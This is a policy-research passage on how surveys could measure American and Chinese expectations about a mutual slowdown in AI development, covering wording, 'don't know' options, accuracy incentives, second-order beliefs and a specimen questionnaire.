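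Among regular polls, the Lowy Institute's question about whether Australians trust China "to act responsibly in the world" comes closest to measuring how people expect China to behave. The share who did trust it rose from 20% in 2025 to 28% in 2026, three points below the share who trusted the United States, so expectations of China can improve within a year. But most Australians still did not trust China, and someone might expect it to respect trade rules without expecting it to slow down AI.

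### How long the changes last

Most of the experiments measured opinions soon after people read a message. GovAI's *Additional data analysis results* reports that the median respondent completed the entire survey in 13 minutes, so most people judged the two policies within minutes of reading the messages. CISS also asked its questions right after people read the news. Neither reports surveying the same people again later, so it is unknown how long the effects lasted.

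Outside surveys, people hear competing messages. Someone who reads a warning about an arms race may then hear a politician argue that the United States has to win. In other work, Kertzer and colleagues found that messages had weaker effects when an experiment described the situation in more detail, which suggests that short, simple messages would have smaller effects outside a survey. But people hear some messages for years, and repetition could make their effects larger or more durable than those of one short article. GovAI suggested testing newspaper opinion articles, citing research by Alexander Coppock and colleagues that found long-lasting effects.

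As individuals, leaders may respond to information much as the public does. Kertzer compared the effects of 162 treatments tested on both political elites and ordinary people, and concluded that political scientists exaggerate the differences between them. But leaders usually judge a rival together with their advisers. In *Diplomacy by Committee* (2025), Kertzer and colleagues found that groups began with a higher estimate of an adversary's resolve than individuals did, and changed it less in response to new information. A Chinese offer of restraint might therefore persuade an American official who reads it alone but not the committee deciding how to respond.

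To find out how long a message's effects last, researchers would have to ask the same people what they expect before they see it, right after, and again weeks later, and compare their answers with those of people who hadn't seen it. Repeated polls like Napolitan's cover longer periods, but they don't show what caused a change or whether individuals changed their minds.

The polls show how quickly opinion can reverse, which is a problem for any agreement that relies on goodwill. The share of American voters who called China an enemy fell from 61% in March to 47% in early May 2026. Negotiators could sign an AI treaty when the share is low, and the Senate could vote on it after the share has risen again.

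## What surveys can and cannot measure about strategic expectations

In the 2024 poll by America's New Majority Project, 74% of voters had no trust in the Chinese Communist Party to keep an agreement limiting AI. That figure is the share of voters who lacked trust, and their answers don't show how likely they thought China was to comply.

### A percentage of people is not a probability

In a hypothetical country, 74% of people distrust the rival and, for simplicity, the other 26% trust it. Pollsters ask everyone how likely the rival is to hold back. The table shows two possible sets of answers and, for each, who would favour restraint at threshold beliefs of 0.33 and 0.67.

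| | Distrusters' estimate | Trusters' estimate | Average | For restraint at 0.33 | For restraint at 0.67 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mild distrust | 40% | 80% | 50% | Everyone | The 26% who trust |
| Deep distrust | 5% | 60% | 19% | The 26% who trust | Nobody |

A finding that three-quarters of a country distrust the rival could be consistent with universal support for either restraint or racing. If the distrust is mild and the threshold for supporting restraint is 0.33, the whole country would support restraint. If the distrust is deep and the threshold is 0.67, even the people who trust the rival would choose to race.

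An average can also hide how many people would hold back. Suppose people hold back only if they put the chance of cooperation at 67% or more. If everyone puts it at 50%, nobody holds back. If half the country puts it at 10% and the other half at 90%, the average is still 50%, but half the country holds back. Pollsters therefore need to publish the full spread of answers, as GovAI did for its 2018 survey. GovAI's *Appendix B* shows that only 28% of Americans put the chance of cooperation with China on safe AI above 60%, although the average estimate was 48%. A journalist could use the first figure to report pessimism or the second to report a nearly even chance.

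People asked for a probability often say "50%" when they mean that they have no idea. Researchers could ask anyone who answers "50%" whether they meant an even chance or were unsure, though some people may not know.

### Vague and loaded wording

"Slowing down" could mean delaying a product by a month, training smaller models or halting all research. People distinguish between these, since CBS News found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. In the poll that Labow describes, the 64% who thought AI was developing too fast did not have to say what speed they would accept.

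Wording may also explain why two polls from 2026 differ. In April, Change Research found that a majority supported "stricter rules" even if the United States might lose its lead. In September, according to Goddard, Americans were split on whether to "slow down" and potentially fall behind. The polls also used different samples and were taken five months apart, so wording may not fully explain the difference.

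Expectations about China depend just as much on the definition of slowing down. An American might see a 60% chance that China would delay a few releases and a 5% chance that it would stop training larger models. Pollsters could tell respondents that a country slows down if, for one year, nobody in it starts training an AI model larger than the largest existing one, but they would have to specify whose largest model they meant. A limit set at the world's largest model would let Chinese labs catch up while American labs stopped, whereas a limit set at each country's own largest model would keep China behind. A definition that favored neither country would have to be longer, and would lose some respondents.

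Translation adds to the problem. The Chinese word *jingsai* can mean an arms race or a school maths contest, while *jingzheng* means competition in general. Having a second translator turn the Chinese version back into English would catch plain errors, but it could miss this difference because both words could come back as "competition".

A survey's wording can also presuppose a race, as GovAI's passage on an "AI arms race" did. Earlier in the GovAI questionnaire, 766 of the 2,000 respondents rated the importance of preventing a US–China arms race. That item included the same description of the dangers, word for word, that GovAI later used in two of its experimental messages. If the survey followed the order of the published questionnaire, about 38% of the control group had already read a warning they were not supposed to see. The warning may therefore have a larger effect than GovAI measured.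 Researchers could check by comparing people who had seen the earlier item with people who had not.

To avoid suggesting a race to respondents, pollsters can ask what people expect before mentioning competition, and give a random half of the sample a version that never uses the word "race". Pew Research Center (2026) took a similar precaution when it asked who was ahead, varying whether the answer favouring the United States or China came first. Splitting a sample makes the results less precise. With 1,000 respondents, the two halves would have to differ by about six points before pollsters could rule out chance. No wording can remove the influence of what people have already heard from politicians.

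### Answers that are not forecasts

Some people probably answer survey questions about China without having a view. In GovAI's survey, 23% said they did not know how the United States ranked in AI research, and 27% said the same about China. Whether the two countries could cooperate on a given AI problem is harder to judge, yet only 13% to 16% said they did not know.

When a survey leaves out a "don't know" option, its findings include guesses. A third of Americans told Pew Research Center that they were not sure who was ahead in AI, and 36% said China was. If the unsure third had been forced to choose and had split in the same proportions as everyone else, China's share would have been 55%, and journalists could have reported that most Americans thought China was ahead.

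A "don't know" option lets people avoid a question they could answer with a little thought. Pollsters can ask people who choose it for their best guess and report those guesses separately. They could also give respondents a short briefing first, but the briefing can slant the answers, and people who have read it no longer represent a public that hasn't.

Like GovAI, Zhang and colleagues replaced each "don't know" with the overall average. This leaves the average unchanged but makes respondents appear to agree more than they do.

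Other respondents have a view of China but use the question to express hostility. Someone angry about spying might put the chance of Chinese restraint at 0% to condemn the Chinese government, while privately thinking it is closer to 30%. Pollsters can look for this by asking the same question about several countries, including the respondent's own. If Americans put the chance at 10% for China and 15% for the United States, they are probably pessimistic about governments in general. A large gap is harder to interpret, because it could come from hostility or from a sincere judgement that China is less likely to hold back.

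Officials may know what they expect but have reasons not to say so in a survey. An American official who wants a larger budget could exaggerate China's determination to race. Another might be willing to accept an agreement if the chance of Chinese restraint were 40%, but claim to need 90% in the hope that China would offer inspections. A Chinese official could do the same, and also risks punishment for departing from the government's position.

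Although anonymity reduces these pressures, an official in a small department may still be easy to identify. Retired officials can speak more freely, but they no longer see current intelligence. A list experiment, which hides each person's answer to a sensitive question, needs far more people than most elite surveys can recruit. With 120 officials in two equal groups, the margin of error would typically be about 36 percentage points.

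### Paying people to be accurate

Researchers can discourage careless or hostile answers by paying people more for more accurate forecasts. They can measure accuracy with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better.

Suppose someone privately thinks there is a 30% chance that the two governments will announce by the end of June 2027 who staffs their channel for AI incidents.

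| Stated forecast | Score if they do | Score if they do not | Expected score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The honest answer has the best expected score. This holds for any belief. If p is what a person believes and q is what they state, the expected score is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

Only the second term depends on the answer, and it is zero when the person states what they believe.

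The reward for honesty may still be too small to change people's answers. If researchers pay $10 for a perfect score of 0 and nothing for a score of 1, the honest forecaster expects to earn $7.90. Answering 0% to condemn China lowers that to $7.00, and many people might accept losing 90 cents to express their disapproval.

Explaining the rewards can also make answers less truthful. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2020), in *Belief Elicitation*, tested a related method that converts a person's score into a chance of winning a prize. When participants received clear information about the incentives, more than 40% of reports were wrong and only 15% of participants consistently told the truth. People were most truthful when the researchers withheld the figures on the incentives. In the published article, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) add that the false reports were biased towards the centre.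 A person who sees a 5% chance of Chinese restraint might therefore report 25%, and a survey that paid for accuracy could make two suspicious publics look more trusting than they are. Researchers could instead just tell people that honesty pays best, but suspicious respondents may not believe them.

### Questions about events that never happen

Rewards for accuracy do not work for the most important question, which is what China would do if the United States stopped. If the United States never stops, there is no outcome to compare with the forecasts, so everyone gets the same payment and respondents gain nothing by answering honestly. Even if respondents think there is a 2% chance that the United States will stop and that the researchers will then pay out, the expected cost of the hostile answer falls from 90 cents to less than 2 cents.

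Even if the United States did stop, forecasts of China's response would be hard to interpret, because whatever made the United States stop could also affect China. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that China would match an unprompted American slowdown. But she expects the United States to slow down only after a serious AI accident, which would frighten China too and raise the chance to 80%. If researchers pay her for accuracy, her best answer is 80%, which would look like confidence that China would respond to American restraint alone. Experimenters can avoid this problem by deciding at random whether the condition occurs, but no government will decide at random whether to pause its AI programme.

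Pollsters can ask people to forecast events that will be settled soon, such as the staffing of the incident channel. The accuracy of those forecasts could show who understands relations between the two countries, and researchers could give more weight to those people's views on a slowdown. But someone could be good at predicting diplomatic announcements and still misjudge how China would respond to an American pause.

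### Guessing the other country's answers

Researchers can check second-order beliefs about the rival, meaning beliefs about what people there think, without waiting for either government to act. They could ask matched samples of Americans and Chinese people whether their own country should slow down if the other did, and then ask each group to guess how the other group answered. The real answers are available as soon as both surveys end, so researchers can reward accurate guesses.

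Work on climate change provides a precedent. The political scientists Matto Mildenberger and Dustin Tingley studied what people in the United States and China believed about other people's views on climate change. *Underestimating belief in climate change* (Jost 2018) summarises their results. Citizens of both countries systematically underestimated popular support for climate action, but seemed willing and able to correct their mistakes. Mildenberger and Tingley also found that American partisans judged their own party's belief in climate change more accurately than the other party's (Pompeo and Serdarevic 2021). If people misjudge opponents in their own country, they could easily misjudge a foreign public.

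Mildenberger and Tingley also told Americans that 98% of Chinese people believe global warming is happening. Barnfield, Szewach and colleagues report in *Information on public opinion has lasting effects on second-order climate beliefs* that those Americans became more supportive of the United States signing a climate accord with China. They suggest that the Americans took this belief as a sign that the Chinese public would support the accord. In an assurance game, good news about what the other side wants should have this effect. But the Americans may have become more supportive without becoming more confident that China would keep its promises.

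Later studies found weaker effects, although they corrected people's beliefs about their own compatriots. Barnfield and colleagues showed about half of 2,801 Germans the results of real polls on climate policy. Two weeks later, that group's guesses about public support were about two to three points higher on most questions. The polls had no significant effect on people's own attitudes. They slightly raised expectations that parliament would act, but this effect was gone two weeks later.

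*What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change* (Geiger, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) studied 3,653 people in 11 countries, including China. Participants underestimated how many of their compatriots held pro-climate views, by about 8 points in Indonesia and 21 in Brazil. Telling them the real figures made them slightly more willing to voice their opinions but had little other effect. Asking people to guess what others think may therefore be more useful for detecting mistrust than for reducing it.

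Researchers have already asked people in China to guess foreign poll results. *From “the Moon Is Rounder Abroad” to “Bravo, My Country”* (Huang, 2021) describes a March 2020 survey in which more than 2,000 Chinese internet users estimated how people abroad viewed China. In North America and Western Europe, a median of 35% had a positive view, but over 83% of respondents chose a higher figure, and about 54% chose one above 60%. If people in China still overestimate their country's popularity, they could also overestimate how many Americans would welcome a joint slowdown. Or they might think Americans like China and still expect the American government to race.

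People who are asked to guess a percentage and are unsure of it move their estimates towards 50%, as YouGov explains, so they underestimate large shares and overestimate small ones. Someone who guesses that 80% of Chinese people believe in global warming, when the real figure is 98%, may just be unsure. Psychologists disagree about how much of the error this explains. Kardosh and Sklar (2026), in *The cognitive underpinnings of minority overestimation*, argue that people also overestimate minorities because rare groups stand out in perception and memory.

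A guess on the wrong side of 50% is harder to explain by uncertainty. In *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support*, Sparkman, Geiger and Weber (2022) found that 66% to 80% of Americans supported major climate policies, while the average guess was between 37% and 43%. Shifting estimates from the true figure towards 50% could not have produced averages that low. Researchers studying AI could add a neutral question whose true answer is similar to the level of support for restraint, such as the share of people in the other country who own a car. If Americans underestimated car ownership in China as badly as Chinese support for restraint, their low guess about restraint would not show particular mistrust.

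People can accurately predict how respondents in the other country will answer a survey and still distrust that country. An American might correctly predict that most Chinese respondents will favour a joint slowdown, but think they are only repeating the official position. Or she might believe they are sincere but expect the Chinese government to ignore them.

### A specimen questionnaire

The six questions below are from the American version, and the Chinese version would swap the countries. Respondents would first read that a country "slows down" if, for one year, nobody in it starts training an AI model larger than that country's largest existing one. Every question would include "don't know" as an option.

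| Question | What it reveals | Answers that could sustain a race |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. If the US slowed down, and China could confirm it, what is the chance that China would slow down too? | Conditional expectation | A chance below the person's own threshold in question 5 |
| 2. If the US did not slow down, what is the chance that China would? | Compared with question 1, whether American restraint would influence China | A low chance in both questions |
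| 3. If both countries signed an agreement to slow down, what is the chance that China would keep to it? (Half the sample also reads that inspectors could visit data centres.) | Compliance expectation, and how much inspections add | A low chance even with inspectors |
| 4. Should the US slow down (a) if China does too, and (b) if China does not? | Whether the person's preference depends on China | Yes to (a) and no to (b) |
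| 5. Would you want the US to slow down if there were a 90% chance that China would do the same? What about 70%, 50%, 30% or 10%? | Threshold belief, without asking for it in abstract terms | A threshold above the answer to question 1 |
| 6. Out of every 100 people who take this survey in China, how many will say that China should slow down if the US does? | Second-order belief, which researchers can score | A guess far below the real number |

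No single answer would be enough to show that expectations were keeping a race going. Suppose that in both countries most people say yes to 4(a) and no to 4(b), put the chance that the rival will slow down at about 25%, and would support a slowdown only if that chance were at least 70%. Suppose also that about 70% of each public favours a matched slowdown, but each public guesses that only 35% of the other does. Both publics would then want joint restraint, expect the other country to refuse it, and underestimate how many people there agree with them.

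If most people gave the same answer to both parts of question 4, the public's expectations about the rival would not explain a continuing race.

Researchers should compare each person's estimate (question 1) with their threshold (question 5), because the average estimate could be well below the average threshold even if a large minority is confident enough to support a slowdown. Asking people what they want (question 4) before question 1 might lead them to adjust their forecasts to justify it, so half of each sample should answer the questions about expectations first.

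Polls of the public don't measure officials' views, so researchers should also put the same questions to officials, AI researchers and company leaders in both countries. In this version, question 6 would ask each group to guess how its counterparts in the other country answered. Foreign researchers may be able to survey only Chinese scholars who advise the government, rather than Chinese officials. If so, American officials should guess what those scholars said. A sample of 100 officials would have a margin of error of about ten points, small enough to tell whether they typically put the chance that the other country would match a slowdown nearer 20% or 60%.
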